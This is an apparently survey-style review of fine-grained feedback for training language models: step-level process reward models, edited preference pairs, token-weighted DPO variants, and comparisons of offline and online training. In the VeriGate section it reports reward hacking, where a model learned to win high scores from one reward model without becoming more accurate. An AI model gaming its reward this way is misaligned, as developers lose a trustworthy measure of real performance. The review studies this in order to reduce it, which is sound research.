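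The preference reward model was also inaccurate, matching human judgments on only 57.2% of pairs. The reward model for missing information, which also compared whole answers, matched them on 70.9%. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from asking annotators about specific faults instead of overall quality.

The separate rewards conflicted, and marks on individual sentences don't determine how much each kind of error should count. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, the answers grew from about 102 to 179 words and copied heavily from the source passages. When they removed the reward for factual accuracy, the model answered more directly but invented more.

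### Judging each step of a solution

Mathematical reasoning divides naturally into steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions and used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so one doubtful step lowers the whole score.

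The researchers deliberately stopped labelling at the first wrong step. Step labels therefore give the same information as whole-solution labels when a solution is correct, and add only the location of the first mistake when it is wrong. The reward model learns nothing from the steps after that mistake, whereas TWA still lowers the probability of any later spans that annotators marked.

They did not use these scores to fine-tune the model that wrote the solutions, so the scores did not change the probability of any token in that model. Instead, the model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the process reward model picked one. This solved 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH. On recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model picked correctly from 100 solutions 72.9% of the time. An outcome reward model, trained only on whether the final answer was right, reached 63.8%,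 and taking the most common answer reached 61.3%.

These two reward models had very different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to compare the labels fairly. They used their large process reward model in place of human annotators and trained small reward models on the same solutions, each using one of three kinds of label: the large model's judgments of the steps, its judgment of the whole solution, or only whether the final answer was right.

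Step labels gave the best results for every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The large model's whole-solution verdicts worked better than checking the final answer, because some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. The comparison therefore shows two separate gains, one from making whole-solution labels more accurate and a further one from locating the first mistake.

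Lightman and colleagues add that an error's location matters most on hard problems, where nearly every solution contains an error. Their results suggest that many outcome labels can match a small number of step labels. They think this explains why Uesato and colleagues (2022), who worked on easier school problems with less data, found similar final accuracy with both kinds of label.

However, a better reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model after training. When a process reward model picks from a fixed set of solutions, its mistakes can only affect which one it picks. In reinforcement learning, the language model can learn to produce outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as denser than outcome rewards but harder to collect, and easier to exploit if they measure the wrong thing.

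### Combining step scores with outcome rewards

Automatic checks of final answers provide a reliable but coarse reward. Much recent work supplements this reward with step scores, most simply by mixing the two in fixed proportions. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) combines a reward for the right final answer with one for the share of steps that match a reference solution, in proportions from 10:90 to 90:10. A correct solution that takes a different route from the reference may lose reward.

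*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) switches between the two signals instead of mixing them. It builds on GRPO, which raises the probability of every token in the right answers to a prompt and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. If all the answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the reward. When a model solves a problem 5% of the time, there is about a 66% chance that eight attempts will all fail. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had no correct attempt on 45.6% of the MATH prompts and 82.9% of a harder set.

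VeriGate uses a process reward model only when every attempt at a problem fails. It gives each token the sum of the step scores from the token's step to the end of the solution, and compares this sum with the average over all steps of all the attempts. Training makes a token more likely if its sum is above average and less likely if it is below. Agrawal and colleagues argue that later steps give useful evidence about an earlier one, because a step that looks good may not lead to progress.

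The rule doesn't always identify the bad step. Suppose every attempt has four steps and the process reward model scores each step 0.5. The sums are then 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, with an average of 1.25. Training would make the first two steps more likely and the last two less likely, although all four have the same score. When all scores are positive, early steps get larger sums because more steps follow them.

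The researchers trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The table gives the plain average for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, calculated from their results.

| Method | What training uses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Final answers only | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | Final answers only, with a correction for bias in GRPO | 26.6% |
| Step scores combined into one score per solution | Process reward model only | 10.0% |
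| The same combined score, with the switch | Final answers, or the combined score if all fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the switch | Separate step scores only | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | Final answers, or separate step scores if all fail | 27.8% |

VeriGate scored 3.0 points higher than GRPO on the smaller model. The paper's figure of about 20% is an average of relative gains. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 1.6 points. More than two thirds of the smaller model's total gain came from AMC, a benchmark of school competition problems.

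Most of the improvement seems to come from knowing when to use the step scores. With a single combined score, adding the switch raised the average from 10.0% to 26.7%. Keeping the step scores separate added only another 1.1 points. Without the switch, separate scores were clearly better than a combined one, but both were worse than checking final answers alone, so reliable labels on final answers were more useful than unreliable labels on individual steps.

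When the model was trained on the combined score alone, the process reward model's scores rose quickly while the share of right answers hardly changed. On a set of hard prompts, the resulting solutions averaged 0.51 from that reward model but only 0.03 from a different one, while VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The model trained on combined scores had learned to get high scores from one particular reward model, a form of reward hacking. VeriGate reduced this problem, but under 2% of its answers to the hard prompts were right, about the same as with the combined score.

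Other methods try to spread an outcome reward over tokens without a separate judge. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the model's next-token probabilities to decide where in an answer the reward should go. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) also derives token-level credit from the model's own answers. VinePPO (2024) instead restarts the model from intermediate points and measures how often it succeeds, much as per-step DPO does. These methods need no paid annotations, but restarting takes more computation, and a model's probabilities may be misleading where the model is confidently wrong.

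### Learning to find bad steps from outcome labels

A sufficiently capable judge may not need step labels to learn where mistakes are. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to check solutions. For each solution, the judge writes out its reasoning, labels every step as right or wrong, and gives an overall verdict. Its reward depends only on that verdict. GRPO raises the probability of every token in a judgement with the right verdict, including the step labels, and lowers it for every token in a judgement with the wrong one, unless all the judge's verdicts on that solution agree.

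The judges nevertheless became better at finding the first wrong step. On ProcessBench, which tests this skill on a scale of 0 to 100, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. A non-reasoning model of the same size improved from 63.8 to 77.7. ImplicitPRM, an older method that derives step scores from outcome labels without written reasoning, scored 26.7 with the non-reasoning model and the same 3,200 solutions, and only 41.5 with 197,000 solutions.

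So the same coarse labels led to very different results, depending on how the model learned from them. Fan and colleagues think that checking individual steps helps the judge reach the right verdict, so rewarding right verdicts also encourages careful checking. They derive a lower bound on how much information the judge's written reasoning contains about the steps:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

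Here $Z$ is the written reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true verdict, and $R$ what the model has worked out before it starts to write. $H(D \mid R)$ measures how uncertain the verdict is at that point. $H_b(P_e)$ allows for the judge's error rate, $P_e$, and the last term measures how uncertain the verdict would remain if the step labels were known. If the first term is 1 bit, the last term is 0.1 bits, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, then the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

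The evidence that the judge can locate an error is its ProcessBench scores, not this bound. The bound would also hold if the judge's reasoning established only that some step was wrong, because that is information about the steps too. The starting models could already find many errors, so the outcome labels strengthened an existing skill.

The bound suggests that the method should work less well when the judge can guess the verdict from a superficial clue, or when the verdict depends only loosely on whether the individual steps were right. The second condition is common when a model acts as an agent, using tools over many turns, because the model can recover from a bad action. On a benchmark of such tasks, the same training raised accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average across three models, and the best model still found the first error in less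 than half of the cases.

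## Making a preference pair point to the fault

Span and step labels usually need a loss that can use them. A developer can instead keep the ordinary pairwise loss and change the pairs. If someone corrects only the faulty part of an output, the original and corrected versions form a preference pair that differs in little except the fault. Another approach takes less work because it keeps the existing pairs and labels and estimates how much each token should count.

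### What an edit does to the loss

Suppose a model answers the train question with "It arrives at 15:45 on platform 4", and only the time is wrong. Correcting the time gives the preferred answer, "It arrives at 15:55 on platform 4". In the earlier example, the preferred answer was a separate attempt with the wrong platform number, so the DPO update taught the model that mistake along with the right time. The edited pair avoids this because both answers give the same platform.

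Let $u$ be the text before the edit, $f$ the faulty text, $f'$ its replacement and $v$ the unchanged text that follows. Write $\Delta(a \mid b)$ for the change in the log-probability of $a$ after $b$ since training began. The terms for $u$ cancel, so the DPO margin is:

$$m = \big[\Delta(f' \mid u) - \Delta(f \mid u)\big] + \big[\Delta(v \mid u, f') - \Delta(v \mid u, f)\big]$$

The first bracket is the correction. The second compares the same ending in two contexts, once after the correction and once after the fault. Its gradients largely cancel because the contexts are similar, but what remains can add up over a long answer. Suppose 300 tokens follow the edit, and training makes each one 1% more likely after the correction and 1% less likely after the fault. The ending then adds about 6 to the margin. With β = 0.1, that alone lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.44, even if the model has learned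 nothing about the correction.

Edits have another drawback, since pairs of nearly identical outputs may be especially prone to likelihood displacement.

### Training a model on its own corrections

CH-Wang and colleagues tested edited pairs on questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question with the document in its prompt. Annotators marked 1,303 spans they disliked in 277 answers, and the model revised these spans one at a time, using the annotators' reasons. It could change the surrounding words if a correction required it. The researchers regenerated any sequence of revisions in which one step changed several places at once.

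Each answer came in several versions, from the original to a final rewrite with every disliked span revised. The researchers built preference pairs from these versions in different ways and trained a model on each set. They also trained one model on ordinary pairs, where an annotator had ranked two separate answers, and another with SFT on the final rewrites.

Four annotators made a total of 263 comparisons between the models' answers to 40 new prompts. A language model made another 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The researchers converted both sets of results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

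| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the difference from the best model | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| SFT on final rewrites | – | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Two separate answers, ranked | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
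| Neighbouring versions, sampled | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| Neighbouring versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | – | 1629 |

The model trained on all the stepwise edits is expected to beat the one trained on ordinary pairs about 73% of the time. The interval for that difference barely excludes zero with human judges but is far from zero with the automatic judge. The 22-point lead over the model trained on full rewrites is not significant.

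SFT on the rewrites brought no improvement, although the same rewrites were very useful as the preferred half of a pair. In the WMT translation experiment, most of the improvement came from imitation, and the contrast with worse outputs added little. The results probably differ because the WMT translations came mostly from better systems, so there was much to imitate. Here the model wrote the rewrites itself and kept most of its original wording.

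Pairs with one edit did about as well as pairs with several, which suggests that precise location is not all that matters. With 277 pairs each, single edits scored 1620 and full rewrites 1612 with human judges, and the automatic judge slightly preferred the full rewrites. A full rewrite usually differs from the original in several places, but each difference is meant to be an improvement. A pair with several differences may therefore work well enough if the label is right for nearly all of them.

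Training on pairs made from the original and the first edit gave clearly worse results according to the automatic judge, although the two answers in each pair also differed by only one edit. The preferred answer in these pairs still contains all the other disliked spans. The sample of neighbouring versions includes later steps, in which the model had already revised most of the faults, and it probably covers a wider variety of corrections.

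Training on ordinary pairs and training on edited pairs also differed in the loss and the starting model. For each type of pair, the researchers tried four losses and kept the one that did best on validation data. Ordinary pairs used DPO, and all the edited types used APO-down, a related loss suited to contrasting versions of the same text. Training on edited pairs started from the SFT model, while training on ordinary pairs started from the original. The SFT stage didn't improve the answers, but it may have made the rewrites easier to learn from.

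The results depended heavily on the choice of loss. Training with plain DPO on the stepwise pairs could degenerate catastrophically, as other researchers had reported for pairs of very similar outputs. CH-Wang and colleagues showed that edited pairs can work with a suitable loss, but not that plain DPO is enough.

The edited pairs also contained information that the rankings lacked, because the model had used the annotators' reasons to write new text. The researchers had not yet tried replacing the annotators' marks with a language model's, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the gain required people. They assumed that each step improved the text, but no annotator compared one version with the next. They acknowledge that an intermediate version may be worse than the original if its style or aims have become inconsistent.

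### Inserting a fault into a correct answer

A developer who already has correct outputs can make pairs in the opposite direction, by adding a fault. Fodeh and colleagues did this for models that extract structured records from text. The preferred output is the correct set of records, and the dispreferred output is a copy with a wrong label, a missing record, an invented record or a wrong link between records. The copy is still valid JSON, so format alone doesn't distinguish it from the preferred output.

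The inserted faults need to be realistic, because a model learns little from rejecting an error it would never make. About 40% of the pairs come from ambiguities that experts had noticed while annotating. For the rest, the researchers ran the SFT model on validation data and counted its errors. If the correct label is $\ell$, the method replaces it with a wrong label $\tilde\ell$ with probability

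$$p(\tilde\ell \mid \ell) = \frac{C(\ell, \tilde\ell) + \epsilon}{\sum_{\ell'} \big(C(\ell, \ell') + \epsilon\big)}$$

where $C(\ell, \tilde\ell)$ is the number of times the model made that mistake and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that gives rarer mistakes a chance. If the model had mistaken one label for a second 30 times and for a third 10 times, the method would choose the second about three times as often.

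Such pairs differ in very few tokens, so Fodeh and colleagues worried about gradient dilution and about correct tokens becoming less likely. Their method, TAB-PO, adds a term to the DPO loss that protects uncertain tokens in the correct output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAB-PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda \, \frac{\sum_t g_t \,(-\log p_t)}{\max\big(1, \sum_t g_t\big)}, \qquad g_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_t < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

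Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ of the correct output, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\lambda$ is the strength of the term. The term is an SFT loss on only the tokens with probability below $\tau$. If 3 tokens out of 100 are below it, each gets a third of the term's weight, instead of the hundredth it would get in an SFT loss averaged over the whole output. The term also trains uncertain tokens before the first difference between the two outputs, where the DPO gradients cancel. In practice it acted most on labels, quoted evidence and links, especially early in training.

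Fodeh and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on patient-clinician messages and scientific texts. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives average changes from the SFT model, with the DPO averages calculated from the results for each model.

| Task | DPO | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical messages, broad labels | −0.6 | +4.5 |
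| Clinical messages, finer labels | +0.4 | +6.2 |
| Scientific texts, relations between terms | +0.6 | +7.9 |
| Scientific texts, terms that refer to the same thing | +1.5 | +10.1 |

DPO after SFT barely improved results on these tasks, while TAB-PO improved them consistently. TAB-PO also beat the best of six DPO-type baselines in 39 of 42 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involved finding the right stretch of text.

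The comparison does not isolate the benefit of pointing to the fault, because the protective term is also further SFT on the tokens that the model finds hardest. Performance fell when the researchers chose the inserted faults less carefully or weakened the protective term, so both seem to contribute. The method also needs correct outputs and a fixed set of labels to supply plausible wrong answers, and open-ended questions have no such set.

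### Giving tokens different weights

Most preference datasets contain neither corrections nor marked faults. Several recent methods try to make better use of such data by weighting tokens differently in the DPO margin:

$$m = \sum_t k^w_t \, \Delta^w_t - \sum_t k^l_t \, \Delta^l_t$$

Here $\Delta^w_t$ and $\Delta^l_t$ are the changes in the log-probability of token $t$ in the preferred and dispreferred outputs, and $k^w_t$ and $k^l_t$ are the weights. Ordinary DPO sets every weight to 1. If the weights were 1 on the fault and its correction and 0 elsewhere, training would work much as it does with perfect span labels, but it is difficult to find good weights without those labels.

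The simplest rule is Saini and colleagues' frequent-token mask, which gives zero weight to every token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the tokens in 4,000 training pairs. About 50 types exceed that threshold. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the mask raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 50.4% to 53.1%.

However, this result depended heavily on the threshold. Masking about 25 of the most frequent token types lowered the win rate to 48.2%, and masking about 100 lowered it to 42.7%, both worse than plain DPO. If frequent tokens were simply diluting the signal, masking 25 of them should have brought part of the benefit.

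Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, take the weights from an earlier DPO run. They first train a model with ordinary DPO and calculate its token rewards, $\hat r_t = \beta \log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\hat\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give the token. They then train a second model with the weights

$$k^w_t = 1 + \alpha \hat r_t, \qquad k^l_t = 1 - \alpha \hat r_t$$

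where $\alpha$ is a positive number small enough to keep the weights positive. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a token with a reward of 0.2 gets a weight of 1.1 in a preferred output and 0.9 in a dispreferred one.

This can reduce the harm from incidental differences. In the earlier pair with two different platforms, the preferred answer had the right time but wrongly said "platform 2". If other pairs had taught the first model that platform 2 was wrong, "2" would have a negative reward and a weight below 1. The second run would still make "2" more likely, but by less than ordinary DPO would.

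In four combinations of model and preference judge, TGDPO's win rate was 1.7 to 6.2 points higher than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 to 4.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. TGDPO was also more stable when Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss stopped falling. DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 41.7% to 30.7%, about where the model had started, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%.

Token rewards change during training, so Zhao and colleagues recompute the weights continually. They treat each reward as a true value plus noise and ask which weights make the margin least noisy for a given total signal. The answer is

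$$k_t \propto \frac{|r^*_t|}{\sigma^2_t}$$

where $r^*_t$ is the true reward and $\sigma^2_t$ the variance of the noise. With equal rewards, a token with four times the noise variance gets a quarter of the weight. Neither quantity is observable, so Se-DPO estimates the weights from the current token rewards and the reference model's uncertainty, and scales them to average 1 in each output.

These weights use the size of a reward but not its sign. If DPO has credited the wrong platform number as strongly as the right time, and the reference model was equally uncertain about both, Se-DPO gives both the same extra weight.

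TBPO, a method by Nguyen and colleagues, compares the two outputs token by token instead of as wholes. At each position, up to the end of the shorter output, it treats the preferred output's token as the better one, and it averages the resulting losses. A correction term accounts for the different text before each token. In DPO, a large margin at one position weakens the training signal at others, which TBPO avoids by computing a separate loss for each position. Llama 3 8B averaged 70.5 on six benchmarks with TBPO, compared with 66.2 with DPO, and its accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K was 79.2%, compared with 74.2%.

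TBPO matches tokens by position, which is crude. If one answer begins "The train arrives" and the other begins "It arrives", every later word is shifted by one position, so TBPO compares "train" with "arrives".

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, address a different problem, that of preference labels that are the wrong way round. They rank all the tokens in a training batch by the probability the model gives them, and express each rank as a number $F$ from 0 to 1. For the two tokens at position $t$, both get the weight

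$$k_t = \gamma \exp\big(-\rho\,(F^l_t - F^w_t)\big)$$

with $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$ in the experiments. If the model finds the dispreferred token much more probable than the preferred one, PORT takes this as a sign that the label may be wrong and reduces the weight. When the researchers reversed 30% of the labels, PORT won 67.6% of comparisons with Llama 2 7B, against 56.8% for DPO. With Qwen3-4B, it won 53.6% against 46.3%.

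This rule can also reduce the weight of the most useful labels. A model that confidently writes "15:45" will rank it above the correct "15:55", so PORT gives less weight to the label that would correct this error.

### Where the extra information comes from

None of these methods requires anything new from annotators, so any information about why one output was better must come from the existing labels, the models or an assumption.

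TGDPO gets much of its information from the other pairs in the dataset. A phrase that appears mostly in dispreferred outputs tends to get a low reward from the first DPO model, and the second run uses these rewards to weight the tokens in each pair. The rewards help locate the fault, but their information was already in the labels and has the same limits, so the weights can't separate two phrases that always appear together. Se-DPO combines the same kind of evidence, as it builds up during training, with the reference model's uncertainty.

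Frequent-token masking relies on the assumption that very common tokens rarely decide a preference. This is often true, but when it isn't, the mask can hide the reason for the preference. In one dataset that Saini and colleagues examined, the 50 or so most frequent token types included the digits 1 to 4. A mask built from that dataset would remove the difference between platforms 2 and 4 from the margin. That helps if the annotator cared only about the time, but not if they cared about the platform.

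TBPO assumes that the better output is better at every position, which is false for many pairs. TBPO can still help on average if the wrong comparisons cancel out across the dataset. PORT relies on the model's existing predictions, which help against random labelling errors but can't reveal mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

### Did the gains come from finding the right tokens?

Changing the token weights changes which tokens receive the signal, but it can also change the size of the margin, the effective value of β and the speed of training. To show that a method benefits from finding the right tokens, researchers need to compare it with weights that have a similar overall effect but emphasize other tokens. The controls they ran differ in how well they do this. The first four rows below are for 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, and the last is for Llama 2 7B with reversed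 labels. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | DPO | Method's score | Control or closest comparison | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent-token mask | 50.4 | 53.1 | Masking 50 random token types | 50.2 |
| TGDPO | 41.7 | 43.9 | Weights from a weaker DPO model | 42.8 |
| Se-DPO | 40.8 | 50.6 | Weights frozen early in training | 41.2 |
| TBPO | 66.2 | 70.5 | Similar loss on whole outputs | 65.7 |
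| PORT | 56.8 | 67.6 | Best of nine whole-output methods | 64.8 |

The random mask is a weak control. It removes as many token types as the frequency mask, but 50 types chosen at random from a vocabulary of over 100,000 make up hardly any of the text. Using Llama 3's vocabulary, Saini and colleagues found that the 50 most frequent types made up about 36% of the response tokens. Training with the random mask is therefore almost the same as ordinary DPO, so similar scores are expected.

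Zhu and colleagues tested TGDPO with token weights from two DPO models, one that scored 41.7% and one that scored only 34.8%. The final scores were close on AlpacaEval 2 and identical on Arena-Hard. They regard this as a strength, because the method tolerates poor weights, but it could also mean that the gain depends little on which tokens get the extra weight. The weights clearly mattered in another experiment, which began from a model that had only been through SFT. There, TGDPO reached 12.8% with weights from a DPO model and 26.9% with weights from a model trained with SimPO, a related method. Shuffling the weights among tokens would test more directly whether their placement matters.

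With its weights frozen, Se-DPO improved on DPO by only 0.4 to 0.6 points in all four settings, which shows that merely making the weights unequal brings little benefit. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the weights must change as the model learns. But they froze the weights soon after training began, when the token rewards were still small and noisy, so the control doesn't show how well good fixed weights would work. The DPO and TGDPO scores in their main comparison are identical to those in the TGDPO paper. If they reused those results, small differences in the training setup may account for part of the gap.

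TBPO has the most informative comparison, because its baseline applies the same family of losses to whole outputs. That baseline scored lower than DPO with both models tested, so the change of loss function alone doesn't explain TBPO's gain. Two ways of estimating the correction term gave almost the same results, so Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to comparing tokens at each position. The comparison doesn't show that the method identified the tokens that mattered to the annotators, because separate losses at each position also spread training more evenly over an output.

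PORT's main comparisons are all with methods that work on whole outputs or whole pairs. The settings that Zhu and colleagues chose limit its token weights to between about 1.1 and 2.0, so every token counts for more than it does in ordinary DPO. The typical weight of around 1.5 has much the same effect as a larger β. A run with every weight fixed at 1.5 would separate this effect from the benefit of weighting tokens differently.

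Saini and colleagues ran several rival methods under a common setup, trying three values of β for most of them. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the frequency mask scored 53.1%, TGDPO scored 52.0%, two other methods that select or weight tokens scored 51.4% and 50.7%, and DPO scored 50.4%. The order was the same with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The exact ranking is uncertain because the researchers were comparing rivals with their own method and the reported uncertainties are around 0.5 to 0.7 points. But a fixed list of common tokens did at least as well as weights estimated by a model, which suggests that those weights captured little more about the annotators' reasons than a word count could.

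## Other explanations, and cases where whole-output feedback works

If a list of common words can improve DPO as much as weights estimated for each token, poor attribution may not be the main limit on DPO. The labels may be wrong, the loss may reward the wrong change, training may go badly, or the outputs may come from a model unlike the one being trained. Researchers can test each possibility by changing it alone and keeping whole-output labels. If DPO then beats SFT, whole-output labels weren't the obstacle, at least in that setting.

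### Unreliable labels

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied SFT and DPO on tasks that people can't supervise reliably. To imitate a poor supervisor, they had a small language model write the example answers for a larger model's SFT. A classifier built from the same small model then chose one answer from each pair that the larger model wrote, and these choices became the labels for several rounds of DPO. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following. The supervisors had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the trained models had 7 or 70 billion.

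After SFT, the larger model was more accurate than its supervisor in all four settings. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. To find out why, the researchers replaced the classifier on the mathematics problems with an oracle that checked answers against the correct solutions. With the oracle's labels, DPO improved on SFT, even when the model had learned from faulty examples. The oracle still gave only one label per pair of answers, so the improvement came from more accurate labels, not more detailed ones.

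The best β also depended on label accuracy. With the oracle, smaller values consistently worked better because they let the model move further from the SFT model. With the unreliable classifier, small values made the model worse, and only a narrow range of large values helped. But a large β keeps the model close to the SFT model, whose errors DPO was supposed to correct.

If annotators choose the wrong answer at random in 30% of pairs, three updates in ten push the wrong way and cancel three of the seven correct ones, which leaves 40% of the signal. Getting a signal as clear as error-free labels would give then takes about six times as many pairs (1/0.4²). More pairs don't help with systematic errors, which Ye and colleagues point out weak supervisors tend to make.

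The same unreliable comparisons were useful when the researchers used them to revise the SFT data instead. In their method, iterative label refinement, they split the examples in half, trained a model on each half, and used it to answer the prompts in the other half. If the classifier rated a new answer above the existing example, the new answer replaced it, up to 15% of the dataset per round. They then ran SFT from scratch on the revised data. This beat DPO modestly in all four settings. On the mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed between about 35% and 39% across all rounds of both methods. Replacing examples without using the classifier made the model worse, so its comparisons did contain information.

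A test with human workers under time pressure gave similar results. They had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and up to a minute for each comparison. Refinement improved the 70-billion-parameter model in both rounds. DPO improved it slowly with a large β. With a small β, DPO improved it quickly at first but then hardly at all.

Ye and colleagues did not test span labels, so better attribution might also have helped DPO here. But an unreliable supervisor would probably put many of the labels in the wrong places too.

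### What the loss rewards

DPO can also disappoint because its loss isn't the quantity developers care about. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that preference data by themselves support only one kind of evaluation, the win rate (the chance that a judge prefers the model's output to a competitor's). They show that the win rate can fall even as the DPO loss improves. One reason is harmful likelihood displacement, which moves probability to worse outputs outside the dataset, but the mismatch remains even if every preference pair is new.

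SFT on preferred outputs has a different limitation. Let $q(y)$ be the chance that output $y$ beats a random output from the starting model. If both outputs in each pair come from that model and training fits the preferred ones perfectly, the new model's win rate against the old one is:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_y\, q(y)\big]$$

Suppose a model has two equally likely answers and one always beats the other. Counting ties as half a win, $q$ is 0.75 for the better answer and 0.25 for the worse one. The variance of $q$ is 0.0625, so SFT on the preferred outputs gives a win rate of 62.5%, however many pairs the developer collects. A model that always gave the better answer would win 75% of the time. With very many strictly ranked answers, the limit for SFT on the preferred outputs is two thirds.

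A stricter filter raises this limit. In the case with many ranked answers, keeping the best of four instead of the best of two raises the win rate to 80%. If the model's answers are all about equally good, no filter helps much. Filtering can therefore add little even when the labels are perfect and there are no errors to locate.

In theory, DPO and RLHF can exceed the limit on SFT. Zhang and Ranganath tested this by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two preference datasets. They used the same judge model to relabel the pairs and to evaluate the results, so the labels matched the test. SFT did about as well as the theory predicts, and so did DPO with a large β, but RLHF fell well short.

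More accurate feedback didn't improve RLHF. On one dataset, RLHF's win rate over the starting model was between 55% and 70%, depending on β. When the researchers replaced the learned reward model with the judge itself, the win rate was between 42% and 55%. Across their variants of RLHF, the win rate was clearly related to how far the training loss had fallen, but not to β or to the accuracy of the preference estimates. Every variant used whole-output feedback, so the feedback's granularity can't have caused these large differences in win rate.

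### Comparing preference losses on equal terms

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight preference losses in the same way, and all of them beat SFT. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 3-billion-parameter model won 35.6% of comparisons after SFT, 91.2% after DPO and at least 87% after each of the other losses. On Arena-Hard, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.6% after SFT. It scored 19.0% to 21.5% with the four losses that compare the two outputs directly, including DPO, and 13.5% to 17.3% with the four that raise one output and lower the other separately.

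Extra data can't fully explain these gains. In a separate experiment, the researchers used one dataset, UltraFeedback, for both SFT and DPO. SFT alone reached 6.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and adding DPO raised this to 23.4%.

One of the eight losses, ASFT, combines SFT on good outputs with the unlikelihood loss on bad ones, as TWA-seq did in the WMT translation experiment. But ASFT uses the average probability per token (a geometric mean) instead of the probability of the whole output. If each token has probability 0.8, the unlikelihood term in the basic form of ASFT pushes four times as hard as the SFT term. ASFT's success with whole-output labels suggests that TWA-seq struggled partly because its negative signal almost vanished on outputs of average length, although the two experiments used different tasks and data.

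ASFT also shows how much tuning matters. Adding and tuning a β parameter raised its win rate on the Reddit summaries by 43.4 percentage points. Without this, the researchers might have concluded that the labels were of little use.

### Old pairs and new ones

Several research groups have compared offline training, which uses a fixed set of outputs, with online training, which keeps generating new ones. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and separately on user requests, where a reward model scored them. In offline DPO, the original model wrote all the answers. In the other versions of DPO, the researchers regularly updated the model that wrote the answers to match the model being trained.

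| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO, answers from a model replaced every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO, replaced at every update | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO, online | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Online DPO gained almost twice as much as offline DPO on mathematics and about four times as much on user requests, although both used equally coarse labels. The answers didn't have to be fully up to date, since replacing the model that generated them every 100 updates worked just as well on mathematics. Offline DPO also started from the model's own answers, so updating the pairs as the model changed mattered. Adding an SFT term to online DPO didn't help, and the researchers note that the preferred answers had not become much less likely without it.

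Pairs from other models can fit a model even worse from the start. *P²-DPO* (2026), a study of models that describe images, scored preference pairs by how well they matched the model's existing probabilities. In a standard off-policy dataset, 68.3% of the pairs had a negative score, a sign that they would be hard for the model to learn from. In one of the study's two on-policy datasets, 8.5% had a negative score.

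It is less clear why new outputs help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) made an especially well-controlled comparison of offline and online DPO, training a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise posts with the same loss, settings and number of updates for both. The online version first trained a reward model on the same human preferences that offline DPO used. The language model then wrote 25 summaries per post, and the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries became the new preference pair. Against human summaries, the SFT model won 26.2% of comparisons, offline DPO 49.7% and online DPO 56.1%.

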